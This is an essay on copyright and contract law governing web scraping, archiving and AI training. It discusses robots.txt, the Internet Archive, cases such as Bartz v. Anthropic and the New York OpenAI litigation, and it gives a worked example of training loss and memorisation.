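The first line names the crawler the rules apply to. The second is a request not to fetch any page whose path begins with a slash, which covers the whole site. The third exempts the press releases, and it overrides the second for those pages because it is more specific. A search engine's crawler with a different name may fetch the whole site, since no rule in the file applies to it.

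A crawler that follows the robots.txt convention requests that file first, looks for its own name and skips the disallowed pages. If a crawler ignores the file, the website's server will still send it those pages unless the owner has installed a separate barrier. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, adopted a formal version, which states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

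The file also gives owners no way to refuse a particular use. They can exclude a crawler by name, but an owner who welcomes preservation and objects to AI training has to guess which crawlers collect pages for which use. Proposals to add preferences about use to the standard have been contentious. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, accused some companies of trying to build their business models into the internet's technical standards, although she accepted that AI crawlers can strain websites and even knock them offline.

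### Why a court might excuse the Wayback Machine

Preservation is the most natural defence, but it covers some uses better than others. A lawyer who looks up what a company promised its customers in 2019 is using the page as evidence, which is not why the company published it. Someone who opens a deleted recipe to cook from it is using the page as its first readers did. After its defeat over books, the Archive would struggle to call that second use transformative. It could still argue that the market harm is slight, because nobody is selling the recipe. This argument is weakest for newspapers that charge for old articles.

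The Archive can also argue that owners have permitted the copying by not objecting. Google won with this argument in *Field v. Google* (2006), the Nevada case about its cached pages. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted 51 of his writings on his own website and sued Google for $2.55 million for letting people open its stored copies of them. Field knew he could add a "noarchive" tag to his pages instructing Google not to offer the copies, and he deliberately left it out.

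Judge Robert Jones ruled that Field had given Google an implied licence, since he knew how to refuse and knew what Google would do if he didn't. Jones also found fair use. The cached copies let people see a page when the original was unavailable, or check how it had changed, and each carried a notice that it might be out of date and a link to the current page. Field gave his writings away, so there was no evidence of a market to harm. Jones also gave Google credit for good faith, because it honoured the usual ways of opting out and removed the copies when it learned of the lawsuit. (Leval would have left good faith out of it.)

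Much of this reasoning helps the Archive, but *Field* was an unusually easy case. Jones found that the plaintiff had set out to manufacture a claim. Google's copies also lasted only two or three weeks, whereas the Archive means to keep its copies permanently. The implied licence depended on Field's silence, so the Archive cannot rely on one when an owner has refused.

Until 2017 the Archive treated robots.txt as a refusal. If a website's current file excluded its crawler, the Wayback Machine hid the older copies too. The Archive then stopped treating the file as decisive, arguing that instructions meant for search engines should not deprive future generations of the record. According to Fines Schlumberger, an owner who wants saved pages taken down must now ask the Archive directly. This is a reasonable policy for a library, since a new owner of a lapsed address could otherwise hide the previous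 owner's pages. But it weakens the argument from permission for every site whose file excludes the crawler. The Archive would then have to rely on fair use, and its willingness to remove pages would be only one point in its favour.

The older policy led to *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007). Healthcare Advocates, a patient advocacy company, had sued a competitor, and the competitor's law firm used the Wayback Machine to look at the company's old web pages. The company had just added a robots.txt file that should have made the Archive hide those pages, but the Archive's servers malfunctioned and displayed many of them anyway. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that it was fair use for the law firm to view and print the pages to defend its client. It also held that the firm had not circumvented a block, because the block was not working. The ruling helps people who use the Archive as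 evidence, but it did not decide whether the Archive may copy and display the pages, since the company had already settled its claims against the Archive.

Some countries give their national libraries a firmer legal basis for copying websites. Legal deposit laws require publishers to give libraries copies of what they publish, and Denmark, France, Britain and others have extended these laws to the web. Since 2013, the British Library and five other libraries have been able to copy British websites without asking permission. Readers can generally see the copies only on the libraries' premises, and each library may show an item to only one reader at a time. This compromise protects the record well but is much less useful to readers, who may have to travel to London or Edinburgh to read a page that was once free online. The United States has no equivalent law for ordinary websites.

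### Public pages and terms of use

Site owners who want to stop scraping often rely on laws other than copyright. Social networks do so partly because their users own the copyright in most of what they post. Site owners also turn to these laws because fair use does not automatically excuse a scraper who has broken a contract or bypassed a security system.

hiQ Labs, an analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their workers might be about to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered it to stop and cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019, and again in 2022, that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether this law applies to pages that anyone can open without a password. People often remember the case as a victory for scraping, but hiQ lost in the end. Later in 2022, the trial judge found that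 it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

To win a contract claim, the owner has to show that the scraper agreed to the terms, which is easier if the scraper had an account, as hiQ did. In January 2024 a California judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. When a crawler visits an ordinary website, perhaps no person ever sees the terms. In 2007 a federal court in Colorado let a website owner pursue a contract claim against the Internet Archive in such a case, but the parties settled before the court decided whether a program can accept an agreement.

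Copyright law may also override the contract. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts in breach of its terms. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint. He reasoned that X did not own its users' posts, and that enforcing its terms would let it create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress had enacted. Users might want their posts to circulate, some copying would be fair use, and some of the material was not protected by copyright. Alsup later allowed X to add claims that the scraping had impaired its servers. It seems right to treat those claims separately, because the cost of answering millions of requests does not depend on who owns the text. That cost can be considerable. Fines Schlumberger reports that bots account for 35 per cent of page views across the websites of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia,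 but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic.

If other courts follow Alsup, Britannica would find it hard to enforce its ban on "computer analysis" of its site against someone who only counted words. But his ruling does not bind other judges, and hiQ's defeat shows that some will enforce terms against scraping. Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic relies heavily on contract and makes no copyright claim. Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped users' posts in breach of the site's user agreement and trespassed on Reddit's servers.

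### When ignoring a refusal becomes circumvention

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and more than 40 other brands, tried to use this section against OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had scraped its websites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it.

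Judge Stein's December 2025 decision in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring robots.txt was circumvention, but let other parts of the lawsuit continue. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Under the statute, he reasoned, a measure controls access only if people need some information or process to get in, and a crawler can reach the pages without either. Stein also held that ignoring the file is not circumvention, because that term describes acts like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. Ziff Davis cited the Healthcare Advocates case, in which the court had treated robots.txt as a technological measure, but Stein distinguished it because the file there could stop a person from viewing pages through the Wayback Machine.

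Ziff Davis then proposed an amended complaint, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore them. Stein refused to allow the amendment three days after his first ruling. He reasoned that a file that works only when the crawler's maker chooses to obey it is still a request, even if every reputable company normally complies.

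This is a sound reading of the statute, but crawlers that ignore robots.txt may still face consequences. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, points out that the opinion "only addresses 1201". Ziff Davis is still suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. If its allegations about the change to GPTBot are true, they make OpenAI look bad, and a judge who shared Jones's view of good faith might count them against OpenAI's fair use defence.

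Reddit has had more success with section 1201 because its case concerns an actual barrier. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its search results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, which sells scraping tools, got past SearchGuard, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to collect excerpts from Reddit posts for its answers. A federal court refused to dismiss the main circumvention claims, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

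The court rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard does not control access to text that anyone can read in a browser. It compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. It also held that Reddit could sue without owning the posts, because the statute gives a claim to "any person injured". The access ruling is consistent with Stein's, since SearchGuard tests visitors before letting them in and robots.txt does not. The court has not yet decided whether Reddit's allegations are true.

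Google also sued SerpApi, but a California judge dismissed its complaint in July 2026 and allowed it to file a new one. The statute protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had said too little about its licences from the owners of the material in its search results. Reddit had described its agreement with Google in much more detail. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, found it obnoxious for a company that grew by scraping the web to sue someone else for scraping. The criticism has some force, but Google is less inconsistent than it looks because its search crawler obeys robots.txt.

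These claims could restrict computational analysis even where copyright permits it. As Loeb & Loeb note, appeals courts disagree about whether a circumvention claim needs any connection to copyright infringement. If it does not, a researcher who got past a bot check to count how often news sites use "harbour" could be liable, even though the count would almost certainly be fair use. Since 2021 a federal exemption has let university researchers unlock films and e-books for computer analysis, but it does not cover websites. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that journalists and researchers need automated tools to check facts and gauge public opinion online. His concern seems justified, since a bot check can block researchers counting words as well as companies copying articles for resale.

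On 6 October 2026, the Canadian news publishers Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario. PayAuthors' *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026) describes the case as the first against the company by news organisations. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied their articles to develop Claude and still scrapes their sites to answer users' questions. They also accuse it of breaching their terms of service and circumventing measures meant to restrict copying, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Karadeglija, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

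The same four publishers and the broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada brought similar claims against OpenAI in November 2024. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), so the lawsuit can proceed in Ontario. The law firm RBS explains that the lower court accepted that the publishers' terms of use were contracts connected to the province when it decided that it had jurisdiction. This does not establish that OpenAI broke those terms, but the rule that defeated X's contract claim comes from American copyright law and does not bind a Canadian judge, so the publishers may get further with their terms than X did.

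### Publishers that block the Archive

Many publishers now refuse the Internet Archive as well as AI companies. Deck and Tameez (2026) examined news sites' robots.txt files in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, an article for the journalism publication Nieman Lab. In January 2026 they found 241 sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive, about 80 per cent of them owned by USA Today Co. By May the total was 382, of which 342 were local news sites. The list covered ten countries, though the vast majority of sites were American.

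The 59 per cent increase may overstate how quickly the practice spread, because in May the reporters looked for additional crawler names and checked sites beyond their original list. Some publishers also disallow a crawler that the Archive says it does not use. The figures are therefore more reliable evidence of what publishers want than of what is missing from the archive. Blocks that name the right crawler do seem to work. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that the Archive appears to respect them, for example at *El País* and *Le Monde*, despite its 2017 change of policy.

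Publishers say they fear that AI companies will take articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn of the *Guardian*, who called the Archive's API "an obvious place to plug their own machines into" but considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky. Graham calls the fears understandable but unfounded, because the Archive limits bulk downloads and monitors traffic for abuse.

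No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, but archived pages have ended up in training data. In 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed C4, a training collection that Google made from Common Crawl, and found that the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among some 15 million websites. Concern about AI cannot explain every block, since the *New York Times* was already excluding one of the Internet Archive's crawlers in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

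A publisher that hopes to sell AI companies access to its old articles has a sensible reason not to leave a free copy elsewhere. Nieman Lab quoted a comment on the blocks by J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat: "This absolutely sucks. It’s also rational." But blocking the Archive doesn't stop crawlers from visiting the publisher's own site, and it harms everyone else.

Other journalists bear some of that loss. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, depends on archived stories from outlets that have closed, and was one of more than 200 journalists who signed a petition supporting the Archive. Newspapers that block the Archive may need it too. Graham says a senior researcher at the *New York Times* thanked him for the Wayback Machine, which the researcher's team uses every day to find material the paper no longer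 has.

The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the Archive is trying to reach agreements with publishers, and that the *Guardian* worked with it on limits instead of shutting it out. The Archive is also helping to teach newsrooms to preserve their own work, with a target of 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). That would save many stories that might otherwise be lost when a newspaper closes or redesigns its website. But a newspaper's own archive is a poorer substitute for an outside one when the newspaper quietly changes a story after publication, because only the newspaper would have the original version.

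## Training generative models: whether the purpose is still non-expressive

An AI developer that downloads Common Crawl's files starts with the same copies as a linguist who wants to count the words in them. Both run programs on the text without showing it to readers. But the linguist produces a table of word frequencies, while the developer produces a model that can write. The two sides disagree about whether the developer has merely extracted facts about language or exploited the authors' expression.

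### From text to parameters

A developer first collects text, much of it by crawling the web or downloading other people's crawls. In a motion asking Judge Stein to rule that its training was fair use, OpenAI (2026) says that a useful language model requires hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. The developer then filters the text, for example by removing duplicates and spam.

Next, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. "Fog" might be one token and "harbour" two. Anyone with the list of tokens can turn the numbers back into the original sentences, so the tokenised file is still a complete copy, much as the law now treats a piano roll as a copy of a tune. The developer may have made three copies of a book before training begins.

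The model is a very long formula that takes a run of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random, and OpenAI's models have up to trillions of them. At each step of training, a program runs an excerpt through the model, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. In OpenAI's example, the excerpt is "drink red wine with", and the model gives "chicken" a probability of 35 per cent and "beef" 20 per cent. If the next word is "beef", the adjustment makes "beef" more probable after those words.

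The program repeats this millions of times with different excerpts. OpenAI also tests the model on text that it kept out of training, and treats the result as its main measure of progress because the result shows whether the model has learned patterns that apply to new text. After further training, the model answers questions and declines some requests. To write a reply, the system picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

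### The loss for a four-word sentence

Developers call the number that training reduces the loss. For a text made up of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is:

*L* = −[ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token, given the first, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign keeps the loss from being negative. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the text would have a loss of zero.

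Take the sentence from page B of the three-page web, "Fog closed the harbour", and treat each word as one token. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Tokens before it | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | none | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| closed | Fog | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| the | Fog closed | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| harbour | Fog closed the | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The last column adds up to a loss of 9.903. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter θ rose slightly, and replaces θ with θ − η(∂*L*/∂θ), where η is a small number that sets the step size. If the new parameters raise the probability of "harbour" from 0.20 to 0.25, the last entry falls to 1.386 and the total to 9.680. In practice, developers average the loss over many excerpts before each adjustment.

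"Harbour the closed fog" contains the same four words, so a word-count table would be identical for both sentences. But a trained model would give those words much lower probabilities in that order, so the loss would be much higher.

### Facts about language, or a writer's choices

Training depends on which words a writer chose and how she arranged them, and her expression lies in those same choices. Critics conclude that developers extract what copyright protects. Defenders reply that a statistic about many writers' choices is not itself a choice any of them made.

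Each side is right about part of what a model retains. Sinclair's finding that the subjects of "set in" tend to be unpleasant was also a statistic about the choice and order of words, and nobody owned it. A model that gives "the" a high probability after "closed" reflects a similar fact about how thousands of writers use the language. But the training loss would also fall if the parameters made "wet coat" probable after "The fog sat on the harbour like a", and that simile is one writer's expression.

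OpenAI concedes that nothing in this stage of training lets a model distinguish common features of language from passages that recur because a particular copyrighted work is popular. The company relies on other measures to prevent copying, such as removing duplicates from the training data, training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering their output.

A single book usually has little influence on a model. A 100,000-word novel makes up one ten-millionth of a trillion-word corpus, so most of what the model retains from it is probably what it shares with other books. That is less true of a famous novel that thousands of websites quote. Sag's third premise, that the process yields facts about works and little of their expression, was obviously true of HathiTrust's page numbers, but it needs testing for a generative model, which may retain enough of a text to reproduce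 it.

### The case for extending the argument

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the New York litigation, supports neither party. Sag argues that the principle behind the earlier cases already covers training, unless the training causes significant market harm. He dismisses the claim that models "absorb" expressive value as vague, and would judge how transformative training is by what models produce under realistic conditions. This output-based test is the version of his principle that emerged from *Sega*.

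In *Fair Learning* (2021), the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey emphasize the copier's purpose. They argue that developers generally copy works for what copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, ideas and the structure of language. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, wants photographs of stop signs to teach the car to recognize them, and doesn't care how well the photographs are framed. Lemley and Casey accept that the case is harder when a developer wants the expression itself, so their argument applies less well to a model trained on novels to improve its prose.

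Another law professor, Edward Lee, relies on the value of the technology. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he argues that developers copy works for the further purpose of researching and creating new AI, and that the copying is more transformative when people can use the models to make new, non-infringing works. This is closer to the reasoning in *Google v. Oracle* than to non-expressive use. Judge Parker wrote in the HathiTrust case that a use is not transformative just because it is useful. Lee's argument is also very broad, because almost any technology company could say that it copied something to develop a new product.

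OpenAI combines these arguments in its motion. It argues that the authors wrote their books for people to read and enjoy, while OpenAI copied them to derive "broad statistical patterns", and it cites the tests on unseen text as evidence. The tests do show that OpenAI wanted its models to generalise, but a developer can want a model to write well about new subjects and still value a novel for its prose.

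### Whether developers are after the expression

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel anticipated this problem in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017). He pointed out that earlier cases concerned programs that found facts about works, whereas machine learning could draw value from the way authors expressed themselves. Google, for example, had trained a system on thousands of novels to make its responses sound more natural. Sobel argued that such training might not count as non-expressive.

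Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that developers copy works for their expressive content, encode that content in the model and use it to generate more expression. On her account, this copying, unlike Accolade's, is not merely intermediate, because the model continues to use the copied content.

The Copyright Office took a middle position in a pre-publication report on generative AI training in May 2025. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but rejected the claim that the purpose is inherently non-expressive. Models learn how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which the Office called "the essence of linguistic expression". It regarded transformation as a matter of degree. Training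 is most transformative when the model is meant for research, or for a closed system that cannot replace the originals. Training a model on a particular type of work to produce output that appeals to the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative".

The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in the authors' suit against OpenAI, makes a similar argument. It quotes an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" text. The memorandum argues that OpenAI sought out books because they contain good writing, and that copying novels to build a machine that can write more of them is nothing like copying them to make an index.

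Sag replies with the same argument that defends Turnitin, that a system may capture an author's wording as long as it does not deliver that wording to readers. This answers Charlesworth if a model's output contains little protected expression, because storing useful information in the parameters does not deliver a novel to anyone. It doesn't fully answer the Copyright Office, because people may well read a model's story instead of one it was trained on, whereas teachers use Turnitin to check essays and not as a substitute for them.

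The plaintiffs also cite Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In 2025 he posted that his "research mission" was to have a GPT model write the last two books of George R. R. Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The post was unwise, since Martin is a plaintiff, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It came after the newest model in the case, which was released in 2024, and it does not show why OpenAI copied books in 2018 and 2019.

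*Sega* also shows that copying in order to compete does not by itself rule out fair use. But Accolade won because it sought functional elements that copyright does not protect. OpenAI can rely on this reasoning for grammar and facts about the world, but less easily for a novelist's turns of phrase.

### The comparison with a human reader

Defenders of training often compare a model to a student. OpenAI likens adjusting a model's parameters to a student learning from mistakes on a practice exam. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) uses the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The brief argues that if learning from a work and later competing with it were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

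The law professor Robert Brauneis replies in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that human learners don't get their books for free either. They buy them, borrow copies that a library has bought, or get access in some other lawful way. The Copyright Office likewise says that a student could not copy every book in a library and call it fair use because she wanted to learn from them. Texaco lost a similar case over journal articles that its scientists had photocopied.

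The Office also argues that people retain imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas AI developers make perfect copies and can analyse them almost instantly. Another argument is that a model, unlike a child learning to write, can produce unlimited text at very little cost.

Didion is a better example than most because she copied the stories as well as reading them. Her case supports the claim that a writer may use what she learned from an author without paying him again. It does not support a right to acquire the author's book without paying, or show that the law should ignore the difference between one novelist and a system with a billion users. A developer that bought its books could answer Brauneis but would still have to address the difference in scale.

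Sag's argument does not depend on comparing machine training to human learning. Turnitin doesn't read essays the way a teacher does, and nobody had to decide whether it learned from them. If a training copy is harmless because it communicates nothing to an audience, it is harmless even if the model works nothing like a person.

### Whether OpenAI needed these particular books

The Authors Guild argues that OpenAI lacks the justification for copying that *Warhol* requires. According to its motion, OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledge that they could have built a working language model without Martin's *A Game of Thrones* or Stacy Schiff's biography *Cleopatra*, though copying the books may have helped.

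OpenAI answers that it needed an enormous amount of text and that including whole books was reasonable. It cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the judge reasoned that if using many works was necessary, using any one of them "was about as reasonable as the next".

The objection identifies a real difference from Google Books. If Google leaves a novel out of its index, nobody can find that novel by searching its text, whereas a language model loses little if its developer leaves out one novel. But Michel and colleagues could also have removed any one of the five million books whose words they counted without changing their results, and it would be strange if that made copying each one unjustified. It matters more whether a developer needed copyrighted books as a class. The authors say it could have used public domain works and other text. OpenAI's justification is weak if models trained that way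 would be nearly as good and stronger if they would be much worse, although the authors could then say that their expression made the difference.

### Whether to judge training by its output

In its September 2026 brief, the U.S. Department of Justice asks Judge Stein to consider training separately from anything the models later produce. It reasons that *Warhol* requires courts to examine each use of a work, and that Leval did this when he considered Google's search function, snippets and library copies in turn. In the department's view, training itself reveals nothing to the public, and if a model reproduces part of a newspaper article, the court should deal with that output on its own. The department also argues that output cannot cause the kind of harm that matters if it copies no protected expression. Judges are divided on this point.

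Sag observes that this is essentially the non-expressive use argument, although the government does not use the term. But he thinks the separation is "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a system that reliably produces stories closely copying Rowling's characters, plots and expression. It would be artificial to say that those stories are no evidence of why the developer copied the novels. Lee (2025) similarly conceded to a Senate committee that if a model routinely produced infringing copies, even the training might not be fair use.

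Their view is more convincing than the government's. The first factor concerns the purpose of a copy, and a developer makes training copies to build a model that will produce output. Courts in the earlier cases also considered what the copies would be used to produce. The *Sega* court excused the engineers' working copies partly because of the games that Accolade went on to make.

Neither side in New York is consistent about where one use ends and another begins. OpenAI argues that downloading a book and training on it are a single use, but that training and output are separate uses. The Authors Guild separates the downloading from the training, yet judges the training by the competing books that the models can write. The simplest consistent approach would treat each act of copying separately but consider its purpose. Courts would then give the download some credit for leading to a transformative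 use, and would take the output that training was meant to enable into account when judging the training.

The government also argues that requiring licences would weaken national security, give foreign competitors an advantage, and leave the market to the few companies that could afford the fees, much of which would go to old media companies. Judge Stein may give these policy arguments some weight, since the Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* that courts should consider public benefits. But the national security argument has little to do with whether a use of a novel is transformative. If courts ruled that training needs a licence, Congress could still create an exception.

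The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) calls the brief a "sea change" from the Copyright Office's report, which had treated the source of the books, the purpose of the model and the availability of licences as central. Neither document binds the court, and the government tells Judge Stein that the report deserves no deference. The Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report's release, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that lets her stay while she challenges her removal.

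### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including nearly 200,000 from a file called Books3, at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the downloaded and scanned files in a central library and chose books from it to train its models.

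In his fair use ruling of 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately.

Judge Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on the books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, because they had trained on the books to create something different, not to replicate or replace them. He thought it "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they draw on a book they once read. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised much of the plaintiffs' work, but the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public, and Alsup said the case would have been different if the output had infringed.

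The authors also complained that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books, and said copyright did not protect authors from that. (Two days later another judge of the same court also found training highly transformative, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren and took the threat of competition much more seriously.)

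Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic was entitled to keep the paper copies it had bought, and it replaced each with a digital copy that saved space and was easier to search. It destroyed the originals and did not share the scans outside the company. The Internet Archive, which lost its case, had lent its scans to the public, so the two rulings do not conflict.

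Alsup held that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had downloaded books it could have bought, and it meant to keep them permanently even if it never used them for training. He held that each of these copies displaced a sale, and that buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He also called piracy of books that were available to buy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately used them for a transformative purpose and then discarded them. He did not need this broader claim to rule against a permanent library, and OpenAI now argues that it is wrong.

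Alsup's ruling fits the comparison with human learners better than either side's argument does. Anthropic could train on the books, but it had to obtain them lawfully, as Brauneis says a student must. Alsup's analogy with schoolchildren is less persuasive, because it assumes that the number of competing books makes no difference. His view of training also depended on the absence of infringing output, so it supports a developer whose filters block such output but leaves open how the law would treat one whose filters fail.

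The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. Alsup then allowed the authors to represent everyone with an eligible book in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads, a class covering about 480,000 works. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of about $72 billion. In late summer 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and that the fees for the authors' lawyers were about $101.5 million.

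Anthropic paid because of how it had acquired the books, although people sometimes describe the settlement as payment for training. Alsup had already decided that the training was lawful. The settlement covers past conduct, and it neither licenses future training nor releases claims about what Anthropic's models produce. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's decision, and other judges are free to reject it.

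In another case against Anthropic, music publishers object to its use of song lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes a daylong hearing in October 2026. In remarks that were not a ruling, the judge appeared open to the company's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use too.

### The undecided cases in New York and San Francisco

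Judge Stein has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The authors and news publishers in the combined litigation before him complain about output, unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*. In April 2025 he let the main claims of the *New York Times* and other newspapers continue. *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (IPWatchdog, 2025) reports that he found their many examples of allegedly infringing output made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright.

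In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's output. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that the examples included text based on George R.R. Martin's novels. Stein held that a jury could find this text substantially similar to the originals because it used their setting, plot and characters. He expressed no view on fair use.

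In early September 2026, all sides asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a victory for the *Times* could "wreak havoc" on the AI industry's business models, while a defeat would badly hurt publishers. The parties finished their written arguments in November, but the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) says the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

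The ruling may not settle the matter even for OpenAI. The authors' case concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. OpenAI says that only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 involved books from LibGen, and that it downloaded them solely for training and never meant to build a general library as Anthropic did. The authors dispute this. If Stein follows Alsup, he could find the training fair but still hold OpenAI liable for the downloads. Sag recommends that the court consider the pirated sources under the fourth factor instead of treating the download as a separate use.

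The authors' suit in San Francisco against MosaicML and Databricks, which bought MosaicML in 2023, is also undecided. Both sides have asked Judge Charles Breyer for summary judgment. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that the court moved the hearing from 30 October 2026 to 18 December and has set no trial date. MosaicML admits that it downloaded Books3, one of the collections Anthropic used, so Breyer may have to decide whether a company that trains lawfully can still be liable for taking the books from a pirate collection.

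## Memorisation: when a model can reproduce its training texts

Judge Alsup could assume that Anthropic's models had memorised much of the plaintiffs' books, because nobody alleged that a user had received the text. But memorisation remains a problem for Sag's premise that processing a work yields facts about it and little of its protected expression. Researchers have recovered almost complete novels from some language models, which would be impossible with a word-count table.

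A model has memorised a text if it retains the text closely enough that someone could reproduce it from the model. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from extraction, in which the text appears in the model's output. A model can't output a long passage it hasn't memorised unless someone supplies the words, but it may have memorised passages that no user will ever see. Neither memorisation nor extraction shows that people would use the output instead of buying the book.

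### The probability of fifty tokens

In the usual test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and work out how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. The system picks one token at a time, so the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right token, given all the text before it. The training loss uses the same kind of probabilities, so a lower loss on a passage means a higher chance of reproducing it. For "Fog closed the harbour", the invented figures from the loss calculation give 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.00005, or one chance in 20,000.

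Over 50 tokens, small differences in these probabilities matter a great deal:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts per exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | about 0.5% | 194 |
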